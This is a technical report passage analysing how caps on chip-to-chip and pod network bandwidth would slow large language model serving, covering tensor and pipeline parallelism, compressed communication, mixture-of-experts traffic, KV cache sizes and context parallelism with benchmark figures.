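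Several groups have compared the same model on faster and slower connections, but none changed only the bandwidth. Zhang and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, first normally and then with direct communication between the chips disabled. With one conversation, removing all communication would have shortened decode by 30% in the normal setup and by 53% with the direct links disabled. If the arithmetic took the same time in both, disabling the direct links made each token take about 48% longer.

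In *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving*, Jiang, Glušac and colleagues (2026) tested inexpensive chips from Tenstorrent, which employs one of the researchers. They first ran Llama 3.1 8B over the chips' own fast links, then emulated the speed and delay of ordinary networking over TCP, the protocol most internet traffic uses.

| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 tokens of context | One chip | Eight chips, fast links | Eight chips, emulated TCP |
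|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of one input | 18.0 s | 3.1 s | 8.2 s |
| Decode step for eight users | 99 ms | 17 ms | 42 ms |

Over the emulated links, the chips spent 63% of each decode step communicating, and going from four chips to eight brought almost no further gain. In the main tests, on three dense models (models that use all their weights for every token), the emulated links cut throughput by 23.5% to 67.4%, depending on the model, number format and context length. Much of the loss came from a delay of 100 to 250 microseconds in every exchange, which a bandwidth cap would not necessarily cause.

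Delay also explains much of the difference in throughput in a test on real networks. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) compared TCP with RDMA, which moves data between machines with much less work for their processors, on two desktop machines joined by 200 Gb/s Ethernet. With RDMA, the time for a small all-reduce fell from 143 to 27 microseconds, and the peak throughput of Llama 3.1 8B with tensor parallelism rose by a factor of 1.68 to 2.58. The RDMA test also used newer software and more of the network connections, so RDMA may not account for the whole gain. But throughput on a single machine stayed within about 1%, which suggests that the gain came mostly from faster communication. At 143 microseconds each, Llama 405B's all-reduces would take 36 ms per token, not counting any extra time due to limited bandwidth.

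The test that comes closest to isolating bandwidth measured prefill. *ECHO* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) loaded the NVLink connections between eight A100s with unrelated traffic until a large all-reduce took 2.73 times as long. The share of time that Llama 3 8B spent waiting for all-reduces rose from 20% to 43%. If computation took as long as before, the first token took about 40% longer to arrive. So a moderate loss of bandwidth slows prefill substantially, but far less than proportionally.

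### Sending fewer bits, or hiding the wait

The simplest way to reduce the traffic is to send each number in fewer bits. Xie and colleagues found that 8-bit communication was as accurate as 16-bit on two 8-billion-parameter models. With 4 bits, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell by 0.4 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.7 points for Llama 3 8B. The drop was larger in mathematics, with Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, falling from 49.8% to 46.2%. Using 8 bits in the first half of the layers and 4 bits in the rest restored that score.

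Their method keeps track of the rounding errors and corrects for them in later layers. Without such a correction, 4-bit communication can reduce accuracy much more. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier test on Gemma 2 27B in which the score on science questions fell from 62.4 to 57.5.

In the Llama 405B example, 8-bit communication halves the transfer time at 50 GB/s to about 9 ms, and 4-bit communication cuts it to 5 ms, including the extra numbers needed to decode the compressed values. Measured gains are smaller. Xie and colleagues produced the first token up to 1.16 times as fast on idle links and 1.44 times as fast on loaded ones. They timed messages of 64 MB and more. The 64-conversation decode step sends 2 MB messages, so the fixed delay and compression take up a larger share of the transfer time. 8-bit communication is probably worthwhile under almost any cap, but even the fourfold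 saving from 4-bit communication cannot make up for a link hundreds of times slower.

Operators can also split a batch in half and have the chips compute one half while they exchange results for the other. Choi and colleagues found that this helps only when the batch is large. With a small batch, the chips spend most of their computing time reading the weights, and splitting the batch makes them read the weights twice. In the Llama example at 50 GB/s, overlap hides nearly all the communication, but reading the weights takes 30 ms instead of 15, so the whole step falls only from about 35 ms to 30.

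Model designers can avoid that penalty by changing the layers. In the design that Zhang and colleagues propose, each block starts from the vector as it was before the previous block's result arrived, so the chips can exchange that result while they compute the next block. This design raised the throughput of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 29%, or by 59% with direct links disabled. On a model the size of Llama 405B, split over two servers, the gains were 31% and 57%.

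The altered design lost some quality. When Zhang and colleagues trained 3.5-billion-parameter models from scratch, it averaged 62.9% on their benchmarks, compared with 64.1% for the standard design. They also converted the upper half of an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After retraining on 3 billion tokens, it performed as well as the original and ran 21% faster, but converting more of its layers lowered its scores. The tests included no large models, and an operator would have to retrain a finished model to apply the change. Even when communication overlaps perfectly with computation, a step takes at least as long as the communication, so the 64-conversation step would still take at least 0.92 seconds under a cap of 1 GB/s.

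### Giving each chip whole layers

Pipeline parallelism reduces the traffic much further. Each chip holds consecutive whole layers, runs each token through them, and sends the resulting vector to the next chip. For Llama 405B, that vector is 32,768 bytes, about 1/440 of what each chip sends per token with tensor parallelism. Bhimani and colleagues note that vLLM, the serving software they used, sends two such vectors for Llama models, which doubles the traffic but still leaves it small.

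The drawback of a pipeline is that each token takes longer. The chips read their shares of the weights one after another, rather than all at once as in tensor parallelism, because no chip can start on a token until the previous chip has finished with it. On eight H100s with one-byte weights, Llama 405B therefore needs about 121 ms per token in a pipeline, however fast the links are, compared with about 15 ms if the chips read in parallel.

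On their two machines, Bhimani and colleagues found that tensor parallelism cut the time per output token for a single user to 52–73% of the time on one machine, while a pipeline left it almost unchanged. With Mistral Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion parameters, a user waited 215 ms per token with tensor parallelism and 423 ms with a pipeline.

A pipeline also needs many conversations to keep its chips busy. With only one, seven of eight chips are idle at any moment. Mirzaei and Mitra give the idle fraction as (P − 1)/(W + P − 1), where P is the number of chips in the pipeline and W is the number of separate pieces of work. For eight chips, that is 47% with eight pieces of work and 10% with 64. The formula assumes that the pipeline empties between steps, which good scheduling can avoid. Even then, the Llama pipeline produces only about 530 tokens per second with 64 conversations in eight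 groups of eight, because each chip must read its weights again for every group. Tensor parallelism on fast links would produce about 3,400. To match that, the pipeline would need roughly 400 conversations at once, and all their KV caches would have to fit in the same memory.

Pipelines do much better in prefill, where different chips can work on different chunks of one long input. On inputs of 8,192 tokens, Bhimani and colleagues found that a two-machine pipeline cut the wait for the first token to 63–69% of the single-machine time. For most of their models, that was faster than tensor parallelism. Mirzaei and Mitra also got the fastest first token from an eight-chip pipeline, but tensor parallelism produced later tokens fastest.

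The traffic between the two halves of a pipeline is so light that they could be in different pods. At Meta's rates for Llama 405B on 16 H100s, the boundary between the halves would carry about 164 MB/s in prefill and 33 MB/s in decode. The 1 GB/s limit in the US request for proposals would allow both. Lucid Computing's 125 MB/s limit would slow prefill somewhat, and the 125 KB/s limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed would limit decode to fewer than four tokens per second across all users.

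### Using fewer chips

A model that fits on one chip needs no links between chips to run its layers. Storing each weight in 4 bits shrinks Llama 405B to about 203 GB, which fits on one Rubin chip with 85 GB to spare for KV caches. Smaller weights are also quicker to read. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) collected published timings in which 4-bit weights made models 1.35 to 2.12 times as fast for a single user. In Bhimani and colleagues' tests, going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights shortened the time per token more than adding a second machine did. They did not measure the effect on quality, which an operator would have to check for each model.

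Even without a cap, running separate copies of a model that fits on one machine can be better than splitting it. Bhimani and colleagues calculated that with 64 simultaneous requests, two independent copies would have higher throughput than tensor parallelism for 11 of 13 models. With eight requests, tensor parallelism was ahead for ten of the 13. A per-chip cap would push operators towards separate copies, which would mainly hurt users who want fast answers from a lightly loaded system.

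The estimates below compare the time per output token for each option when Llama 405B serves 64 conversations. They assume the cap reduces bandwidth without adding delay, and leave out the time to read the KV caches, so real systems would be slower.

| Method | 450 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 1 GB/s | 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, tensor parallelism, 16-bit communication | 19 ms | 35 ms | 0.94 s | 7.4 s |
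| The same with 8-bit communication | 18 ms | 26 ms | 0.48 s | 3.7 s |
| The same with 4-bit communication | 17 ms | 22 ms | 0.26 s | 2.0 s |
| Eight H100s, pipeline | 121 ms | 121 ms | 123 ms | 136 ms |
| Two Rubin chips, pipeline, one-byte weights | 21 ms | 21 ms | 22 ms | 30 ms |
| One Rubin chip, 4-bit weights | 11 ms | 11 ms | 11 ms | 11 ms |

On H100s, tensor parallelism is slower but still usable with a per-chip cap of 50 GB/s. With a cap of 1 GB/s, the operator has to use a pipeline, which is too slow for a 50 ms target. On Rubin chips, even 1 Gb/s is enough for this model, because two chips can hold it and their memory is nearly six times as fast. Larger models can still miss the target. A dense model with two trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would need four Rubin chips, and a pipeline would take at least 52 ms per token to read the weights.

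## Spreading experts over many chips

Most of the largest open models released since Llama 3.1 405B, including those in the DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen families, are mixtures of experts. Each token uses only a small part of such a model, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe how DeepSeek designed its model around its hardware. They calculate that training DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and size as DeepSeek-R1, takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

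The memory requirement does not shrink in the same way. Any token may need any expert, so all the experts have to stay in memory. Serving a large MoE model cheaply therefore usually means spreading one copy over tens or hundreds of chips.

### Why more chips make each token cheaper

Each MoE layer of DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts, and a small network called the router picks eight of them for each token. In a batch of 256 conversations, an expert receives eight tokens per step on average. The chip has to read all of that expert's weights to process those eight tokens, so it spends most of its time reading memory.

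A much larger batch solves this. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) calculates that an NVIDIA H200 must perform about 206 operations per byte read before arithmetic, rather than memory, becomes the limit. An expert reaches that point at roughly 206 tokens per step, which requires a batch of about 6,600 conversations.

A server with eight H200s has no room for that many. Its chips have 1,128 GB of memory, and the weights take up 671 GB at one byte each. DeepSeek-V3 has an unusually small KV cache, at 70 KB per token according to Zhao and colleagues, but a conversation of 4,096 tokens still takes up 288 MB, so at most 1,600 fit in the remaining memory. Eight such servers with separate copies of the model can hold about 12,700 conversations, but each copy of an expert still processes only the tokens from its own server.

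If the same 64 chips share a single copy of the model, they have room for up to 29,000 conversations, and every expert receives tokens from all of them. Each chip also reads about 10 GB of weights instead of 84 GB, which takes 2 ms instead of 17 ms. These figures leave out the extra copies of the attention weights that every chip usually keeps. The operator gets both larger batches and shorter steps, provided that the links are fast enough.

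### How tokens travel to their experts

Each chip usually runs attention for its own conversations and hosts a few of the experts. When its tokens reach an MoE layer, the chip sends each token's vector to the chips that host the chosen experts, a step called dispatch. Those chips run their experts and send the results back, and the original chip adds them up, weighted by the router's scores. The return step is called combine. Engineers call both exchanges all-to-all because any chip may need to send to any other.

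For one decode step, the traffic is:

bytes sent per chip = tokens per chip × experts per token × hidden width × (bytes out + bytes back) × MoE layers

Each chip sends out its own tokens and returns results for other chips' tokens, so its outgoing link carries both kinds of traffic. DeepSeek-V3 has a hidden width of 7,168 and 58 MoE layers, each of which routes a token to 8 experts. Each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back, so the traffic is 7,168 × 8 × 3 × 58 bytes, or about 10 MB per token. The tensor-parallel Llama example sends 14.45 MB per token from each of eight chips, or 116 MB in total.

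| Link speed per direction | Most tokens per second per chip | Most conversations per chip at 50 ms per token |
|---|---|---|
| 450 GB/s | 45,100 | 2,255 |
| 150 GB/s | 15,000 | 750 |
| 50 GB/s | 5,000 | 250 |
| 1 GB/s | 100 | 5 |
| 1 Gb/s (0.125 GB/s) | 12.5 | 0 |

These ceilings assume that the links always run at full speed. Rack-scale systems already exceed the ceiling for 50 GB/s. LMSYS measured 13,386 output tokens per second on each chip of a GB200 rack, which at 10 MB per token corresponds to about 134 GB/s. LMSYS's H100 setup produced about 2,800 tokens per second per chip, which corresponds to 28 GB/s. The links account for only part of this 4.8-fold difference, because the GB200 chips also computed faster and used a 4-bit number format for the experts.

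Uneven demand for experts lowers the throughput limits. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *Communicate the Change*, spread a smaller MoE model, Qwen3-30B, over 32 chips and found that on ordinary text the busiest chip had 2.2 times the average load. With the same imbalance, a chip serving DeepSeek-V3 at 50 GB/s would reach its limit at about 2,800 tokens per second instead of 5,000. Operators can reduce the imbalance by placing copies of popular experts on several chips.

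But a token often has several of its experts in the same server. It then needs to cross the slower network only once to reach them, because the chips inside the server can pass it on. Liu and colleagues count traffic between servers this way. With DeepSeek-V3 on four servers, a token has at most three other servers to reach, so in DeepSeek's number formats it sends at most 3.7 MB between servers instead of 10 MB.

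Traffic depends on the model's width, its number of layers and the number of experts each token visits, but not directly on its total size. Liu and colleagues calculate that Qwen3-235B generates 93% as much traffic between servers per token as DeepSeek-V3, which has almost three times as many parameters.

If all of this traffic had to cross the edge of a pod, the cap would make serving far too slow. The whole pod could process only 12 tokens per second with a 1 Gb/s cap, or 100 with a 1 GB/s cap. Even if each token crossed the edge only once in each direction per layer, it would need 1.25 MB of traffic, which would limit the pod to 100 or 800 tokens per second under the same two caps. A single GB200 chip produces more than that, so all of a model's experts have to be inside one pod.

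### DeepSeek's speed limit

Zhao and colleagues used similar arithmetic to estimate the fastest speed at which one user could receive an answer. They assumed one expert per chip and 32 tokens per chip at a time. They counted nine experts per token, because one shared expert processes every token in addition to the eight that the router picks, and they rounded the width to 7,000. Over InfiniBand, a common network between servers, at 50 GB/s, dispatch and combine together take:

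(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

DeepSeek overlaps two batches, computing one while it exchanges data for the other. The link must carry data for both batches in each layer, so a layer takes at least 242 microseconds. Over 61 layers, that adds up to 14.8 ms per token, or 67 tokens per second. With the 900 GB/s links of a GB200 rack, the same calculation gives 0.82 ms per token, or about 1,200 tokens per second.

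Three of the 61 layers have no routed experts, but leaving them out and using the exact width only raises the first result from 67 to 70 tokens per second. The limit depends much more on the batch size, which is 32 tokens per chip here. Reducing it to 16 halves the transfer time and doubles the limit, although each chip then does less useful work every time it reads an expert's weights. An operator with slow links can therefore still offer faster answers by serving fewer users per chip.

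Fixed delays eventually stop this from working. Liu and colleagues timed the two exchanges on 32 H100s in four servers. Even with a single token per chip, dispatch took about 65 microseconds and combine 70 to 80. Over 58 layers, that is about 8 ms, more than half of DeepSeek's 14.8 ms. Delays are shorter over scale-up links, but at the 5.9 microseconds that Choi and colleagues measured inside a server, 116 exchanges still take 0.7 ms. That would use up most of the 0.82 ms, so the figure of 1,200 tokens per second, which Zhao and colleagues call purely theoretical, is far from what current systems can reach.

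For a single user, software can matter more than the network. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes tests of TileRT, which runs the whole decode stage as one continuous program instead of thousands of separate ones. The tests used GLM-5, an MoE model with 744 billion parameters, and inputs of 8,000 tokens. With TileRT, one server with eight B200 chips generated 340 tokens per second for a single user. The fastest result with conventional software was 181 tokens per second, on a GB300 rack with 72 chips joined by fast links. But TileRT serves only one request at a time on each server, so using it for all traffic would be too expensive for most products.

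### A third of the bandwidth, in a model of decode

The most detailed study of how much bandwidth MoE serving needs comes from the University of California, Berkeley. Choi and colleagues wanted to find the cheapest network for serving, rather than to study a bandwidth cap. They modelled only the decode phase of DeepSeek-V3, on groups of 64 and 256 Hopper chips (the H100's generation), and varied the speed of the links.

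They timed each layer's computation on a single chip and fitted a formula for communication to tests on 4 to 32 H100s. Then they searched for the combination of batch size and parallelism that produced the most tokens per second within a limit on the time per output token. The limits were 15 ms for a reasoning model, 40 ms for a chatbot, and 100 ms for bulk work such as generating synthetic data. Conversations averaged 512 or 4,096 tokens.

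The simulated chips could overlap two batches and use speculative decoding, in which a predictor that needs little compute drafts several tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass. Choi and colleagues assumed four drafted tokens, of which the model accepts 80% on average. Checking four tokens per conversation quadruples the number sent to the experts in that pass, so speculative decoding makes messages larger but shortens the wait for each accepted token.

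For short conversations, without overlapped batches or speculative decoding, links of 150 GB/s and 450 GB/s performed almost equally at targets of up to 20 ms per token, because only small batches met the target and their messages were small. Slower targets allowed larger batches, and the 450 GB/s links then performed better. Overlapping the batches removed this difference at targets slower than about 60 ms, because each batch then had enough computation to hide the other's communication. Adding speculative decoding lowered that threshold to about 40 ms. Links of 50 GB/s still performed worse even with overlapped batches, because communication took longer than computation.

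The chips needed speculative decoding to meet the 15 ms target. The batches were then large enough for link speed to matter but too small to split efficiently, and the 450 GB/s links kept a modest advantage. That advantage shrank with longer conversations because the KV caches filled the memory and kept the batches small.

In most scenarios, an interconnect bandwidth of 150 or 300 GB/s gave the most throughput per unit of cost. Choosing the best bandwidth instead of 450 GB/s raised this measure by 6 to 27%. At 50 GB/s, the savings on the network generally didn't make up for the lost throughput. The exception was the 100 ms target with 4,096-token conversations, where each request needs more computation.

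The cost figures come from catalogue prices spread over three years, plus electricity. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that these prices may misstate the network's share of the cost, but they found that the best link speed changed only if the network was much cheaper than they assumed. The gain of up to 27% depends on buying a cheaper network, so a cap that only slows the links on chips an operator already owns saves no money.

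They also compared ways of wiring the chips together. Networks without switches, in which each chip links directly to some of the others, gave 20.6 to 56.2% more throughput per unit of cost than a conventional fast network with switches. Google and Huawei use different layouts of this kind. The layout most like ordinary H100 clusters, with fast links inside each eight-chip server and 50 GB/s between servers, performed worst because most of the tokens had to cross the slow links between servers.

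Spreading the experts over 256 chips instead of 64 reduced throughput per unit of cost at the 40 and 100 ms targets, because the larger exchange took longer and computation became no more efficient. It helped in some scenarios with stricter targets, because each chip read only one expert's weights per layer instead of four.

The model's predictions of step time were within 9.6% of measurements on one server with eight H100s, and within 7.5% of a published trace of DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s, which is good accuracy for a simulation. However, both systems had the usual fast links within servers and slow links between them, and no measurement confirms the prediction for 64 Hopper chips joined at 150 GB/s.

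Leaving out prefill probably makes slow links look better than they are. When Liu and colleagues profiled Qwen3-30B on four H100 servers, communication took 48 to 57% of a prefill step, compared with 11 of 40 ms (about 28%) in a decode step with 128 requests per chip. They also calculated that a 131,072-token input to DeepSeek-V3, on 32 chips in four servers with 16-bit numbers sent in both directions, needs at least 0.41 seconds of transfer time at 50 GB/s per chip. That minimum would rise to about 20 seconds at 1 GB/s and nearly three minutes at 1 Gb/s.

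Faster chips also need more bandwidth. Choi and colleagues expected Rubin to have 4.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 and 6.6 times its memory speed, but only four times its link speed. In some of their Rubin scenarios, the cheaper layouts needed 3,600 GB/s per chip to match the conventional network, twice the bandwidth the team expected Rubin to have. They warned that cheap networks may lose their advantage if memory keeps improving faster than links. NVIDIA's current figure for Rubin is 1,500 GB/s each way, only 3.3 times the H100's, so the imbalance is larger than they assumed.

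As a rough guide, if 150 GB/s is enough to keep a Hopper chip busy, a chip that is 4.5 to 6.6 times as fast needs about 670 to 990 GB/s. A per-chip cap of 150 GB/s that had little effect on Hopper's performance could substantially limit Rubin's.

### Racks against eight-chip servers

Public benchmarks appear to contradict the Berkeley result. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* (2026) compares two systems from the same chip generation, a rack with fast links among 72 chips and servers with fast links among eight. Both ran the same serving software, with inputs and outputs of about 1,000 tokens. At 125 tokens per second per user, the rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per chip. The rack's chips cost more per hour, so its cost per token was lower by a smaller factor, 3.87.

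The summary in SemiAnalysis' *Articles* attributes this to how many chips each system could spread the experts over. The rack divided them among as many as 32 chips during decode, while the servers used only eight. So the benchmark mainly compares systems by how many chips their fast links connect. In the Berkeley model, all 64 chips could still reach one another at 150 GB/s. The two studies agree where they cover similar hardware, as eight-chip servers with a slow network between them were also a poor choice in the Berkeley model.

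The speed targets differ as well. A rate of 125 tokens per second allows 8 ms per token, about half the time allowed by the strictest Berkeley target. At that speed, batches are too small for overlapping to help much. SemiAnalysis recommends the rack for 75 to 200 tokens per second per user, or about 13 to 5 ms per token. In the Berkeley model, slower links bring the largest savings for chatbots and bulk work, at 40 to 100 ms per token.

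Each study also reports its results at the operating points where the systems differ most or where the cost is lowest, and results can vary widely between points. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis describes, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut throughput from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per chip. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes more generally that computation, memory or communication can limit performance, depending on the batch size, number of chips and link speed.

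Comparisons between chip generations are much weaker evidence about the effect of links. In September 2025, NVIDIA published DeepSeek-R1 results for a GB200 rack and a server with eight H200s. The rack produced 3.2 times as many tokens per second per chip in the benchmark's offline test, which has no speed target for users, and 4.2 times as many in the server test, which does. Fast links would plausibly help more when users are waiting, but the rack also had faster chips, and MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, had not verified the H200 results.

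Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) reported that a Vera Rubin rack delivered five times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack on DeepSeek-R1. Both racks have 72 chips, and link speed rose by only two thirds, from 900 to 1,500 GB/s, so better memory, faster arithmetic and new software must explain much of the gain.

*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* calls high-bandwidth links indispensable for MoE layers. That is right for large batches under a tight speed target, but too strong for MoE models in general, because some need only a few chips. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* lists a setup for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that uses eight of the 72 chips in a Vera Rubin rack. Four handle prefill in two pairs, and the other four share the experts for decode.

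Chip makers in both the United States and China are extending fast links to more chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 of its Ascend chips. The SemiAnalysis comparison suggests that a cap that confined fast links to eight chips could make a quick service several times as expensive. The Berkeley model suggests that moderately slowing the links across a larger group would raise costs much less, at least in decode and on older chips.

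### Sending less data

An operator under a cap could try to reduce the traffic, and as with tensor parallelism, the easiest way is to communicate in 8 bits. Liu and colleagues found that doing this in both directions raised the throughput of Qwen3-30B by 18% on uncapped links, with no measurable loss of quality. DeepSeek already sends its tokens out in 8 bits, so switching the return trip to 8 bits as well would cut its traffic by a third, from 10 MB per token to 6.7 MB.

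Liu and colleagues went further with a method called EchoMoE, which relies on a token's vector changing only gradually from layer to layer. In DeepSeek-V3, the inputs to neighbouring MoE layers have an average cosine similarity of 93.7%, where 100% means two vectors point in exactly the same direction. EchoMoE sends the full vector once every few layers, and the other chips keep it as a reference. In the layers between, a chip sends only a compressed version of the difference from that reference. The chips also compress the experts' results before sending them back.

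The method needs some retraining, which took 4.3 billion tokens for Qwen3-30B. The researchers tested the result on 18 benchmarks and ran it on 32 H100s in four servers.

| Version of Qwen3-30B | Traffic between servers | Average score | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 66.9% | 1.00 |
| Mild compression | 54% | 64.9% | 1.12 |
| Medium compression | 42% | 63.1% | 1.23 |
| Strong compression | 25% | 55.7% | 1.43 |

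The loss of 3.8 points with medium compression is considerable for a company that competes on quality, and strong compression would be unacceptable for most products. Simple 8-bit communication provided much of the benefit. A test with real prompts measured the highest request rate at which 99% of requests got their first token within 2 seconds and later tokens at no more than 150 ms each. The original model handled 256 requests per second with 16-bit communication, and 384 with either medium EchoMoE compression or 8-bit communication alone.

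EchoMoE's tests on slower networks are among the few that resemble a real bandwidth cap. The researchers limited each chip's network card to about 25 GB/s and then to 20 GB/s. They also ran the system over ordinary Ethernet at about 2.9 GB/s per server, or 0.36 GB/s per chip. They tried 11 levels of compression on each network.

| Network speed per chip | Throughput gain, 16-bit | Throughput gain, 8-bit |
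|---|---|---|
| 50 GB/s | 1.02–1.43 times | 0.96–1.27 times |
| About 25 GB/s | 1.03–1.40 times | 0.96–1.33 times |
| About 20 GB/s | 1.11–1.73 times | 1.06–1.43 times |
| About 0.36 GB/s | 1.49–2.38 times | 1.86–3.24 times |

Each gain is relative to the uncompressed model on the same network, so the table does not show how much the slower network reduced performance. The 16-bit gains were almost the same at 25 GB/s as at 50 GB/s, which suggests that halving the bandwidth did not make the network much more of a bottleneck for this small model. The gains were largest on Ethernet, but a threefold improvement is far too small to make up for a link more than a hundred times slower.

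For larger models, the researchers tested only speed, using random weights. At about half the original traffic, throughput on the normal network rose by 24% for Qwen3-235B, 15% for DeepSeek-V3 and 9% for Kimi-K2.6. The savings shrink as the experts are spread over more servers, because the full reference vectors have to reach every server. For DeepSeek-V3, the estimated reduction in traffic falls from a factor of 2.12 on two servers to 1.61 on sixteen.

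Network switches can also take over part of the exchange. *INC-MoE*, by Stephan, Puscasu and colleagues at Huawei (2026), describes a design in which each chip sends its tokens to the switch once, and the switch copies them to all the other chips. On the way back, the switch adds up the experts' partial results and delivers only the sum. Copying mostly fills a chip's incoming link, while summing mostly fills its outgoing link. The system splits the tokens into bands and runs both operations at once on different bands, so it uses both directions together. In theory, this cuts communication time by 33% for four chips and 43% for eight, compared with the standard method in which chips pass the data around a ring.

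On four chips with 12.5 GB/s of bandwidth each, the design shortened the wait for the first token by 20 to 33% and raised prefill throughput by 25 to 50%. The test used OLMoE, a small model with 7 billion parameters, and a fifth chip imitated the switch. The baseline processed about 23,000 tokens per second on each chip. At that rate, transfers kept the links busy roughly 70% of the time, so even with this small model, most of the time went to waiting for the network.

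The gain probably doesn't carry over to hundreds of chips. Sending every token to every chip wastes little when there are four chips and each token needs eight experts, since almost every chip hosts at least one of them. With DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts on 64 chips, random routing would send each token to about eight other chips, but the switch would deliver it to all 63, so the incoming links would carry about eight times as much data as necessary.

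Another approach runs attention and experts on separate chips, as in MegaScale-Infer, which Stephan and colleagues cite. Attention needs memory for each conversation's KV cache, while experts need many tokens at once to use their weights efficiently. Separating them lets the operator choose how many chips each gets and send tokens from many attention chips to fewer expert chips. Choi and colleagues note that such systems often split the work into three or four batches instead of two, which hides more of the communication.

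Putting attention and experts on separate chips makes waiting easier to hide, but every token still has to travel to the experts and back in each MoE layer. For DeepSeek-V3, at least 1.25 MB per token moves between the two groups of chips, even if each layer sends only one copy of the token in each direction. The attention chips and the expert chips therefore have to be in the same pod.

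## Long inputs and stored conversations

The KV cache of a long input takes up memory that other conversations could use, and the chips must do far more arithmetic before the first word of the answer appears. Agents make both problems worse because they send the same long text back to the model at every turn. The amount of data that must move depends largely on the size of the cache, which differs about a hundredfold between the models below.

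### The size of a KV cache

For every token, an attention layer computes queries, keys and values. It compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens to decide how much each of them matters, then adds up their values in those proportions. Later tokens need the keys and values again but not the queries, so only keys and values go into the cache. For a conventional model:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

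Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, this key-value cache takes 516,096 bytes per token, or 66 GB for an input of 128,000 tokens. The cache would be 16 times as large if each of the model's 128 query heads had its own keys and values.

DeepSeek-V3 shares more of the stored data among its attention heads. According to *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks*, each layer stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers per token, plus 64 numbers for the token's position, and all 128 heads use it. At two bytes per number, those 576 numbers take up 70,272 bytes per token across 61 layers.

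*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that also compresses the cache along the length of the text. In about half the layers of the larger version, V4-Pro, one cache entry covers every 4 tokens, and in the rest one entry covers 128. Only the latest 128 tokens keep their own entries. At a million tokens, the cache is about 2% of the size it would be with eight ordinary key-value heads per layer, or roughly 5 KB per token. In the less compressed layers, V4-Pro also uses sparse attention, in which each query reads only the 1,024 most relevant entries. Sparse attention alone reduces reading and arithmetic but not storage, because a later query may need any entry.

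| Model | Cache per token | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 66 GB | 516 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 9 GB | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 5 KB | about 0.6 GB | about 5 GB |

Caches are still shrinking. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose layers share part of their cache and store the main part in 4 bits.

### Splitting one input across servers

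A million-token input is too large for Llama 405B on a single server. The cache and one-byte weights together need 921 GB, and even eight of the 96 GB H100s that Meta uses have only 768 GB. Processing the input would also be slow, because the arithmetic for attention quadruples when the input doubles, and at a million tokens it is about five times the arithmetic for the rest of the model. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one of Meta's eight-chip servers would need about 20 minutes to process the input.

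They used context parallelism, which divides the input among servers that each hold the whole model. Within a server, eight chips still share every layer through tensor parallelism. The servers exchange keys and values by a method called ring attention:

1. With N servers, the system cuts the input into 2N chunks and gives each server one early chunk and one late chunk. Late tokens have more earlier tokens to attend to, so this evens out the work.
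2. In each layer, every server computes the queries, keys and values for its own tokens and starts attention among them.
3. At the same time, it sends its keys and values to the next server in the ring and receives those of the previous one. It computes attention on what it has received and passes it on. After N − 1 transfers, each server has processed its queries against the whole input.
4. Each server merges its partial results, weighting them so that the total is exactly what a single machine would have computed. The feed-forward block then needs no traffic between servers.

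Meta prefilled 128,000 tokens in 42 seconds on one server, 11 seconds on four and 3.8 seconds on sixteen. The sixteen servers, with 128 H100s in total, prefilled a million tokens in 77 seconds. These servers had 50 GB/s of RDMA networking per chip. Yang and colleagues also tried servers joined by ordinary TCP networking at 12.5 GB/s per chip. The speed-up was similar on up to four servers, although the links achieved only about 3 GB/s per "rank", which must mean per chip because 3 GB/s for a whole server would have been too slow. The researchers did not report a million-token run over TCP.

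A calculation suggests that it would have worked. Each server passes on (N − 1)/N of the whole cache, divided among its eight chips.

| Link speed per chip, between servers | 128,000 tokens, 4 servers | 1 million tokens, 16 servers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 GB/s | 0.12 s | 1.2 s |
| 3 GB/s | 2.1 s | 20 s |
| 1 GB/s | 6.2 s | 60 s |
| 1 Gb/s | 50 s | 8 minutes |
| Meta's measured total (RDMA) | 11 s | 77 s |

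Because the transfers overlap with attention, limiting the links between servers to 1 GB/s per chip would add perhaps two seconds to the shorter run and very little to the longer one. But a per-chip cap of 1 GB/s would also apply inside each server, where tensor parallelism on a quarter of the shorter input would take nearly eight minutes. If each server were a pod whose eight chips shared 1 Gb/s, the ring would take more than six minutes for the shorter input, far longer than one server alone.

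When most of the input is already in the cache, as in a follow-up question, it can be cheaper to send the queries around the ring. The system needs queries only for the new tokens but keys and values for the whole text. Queries are the smaller message when:

new tokens ÷ all tokens ≤ 2 × key-value heads ÷ query heads

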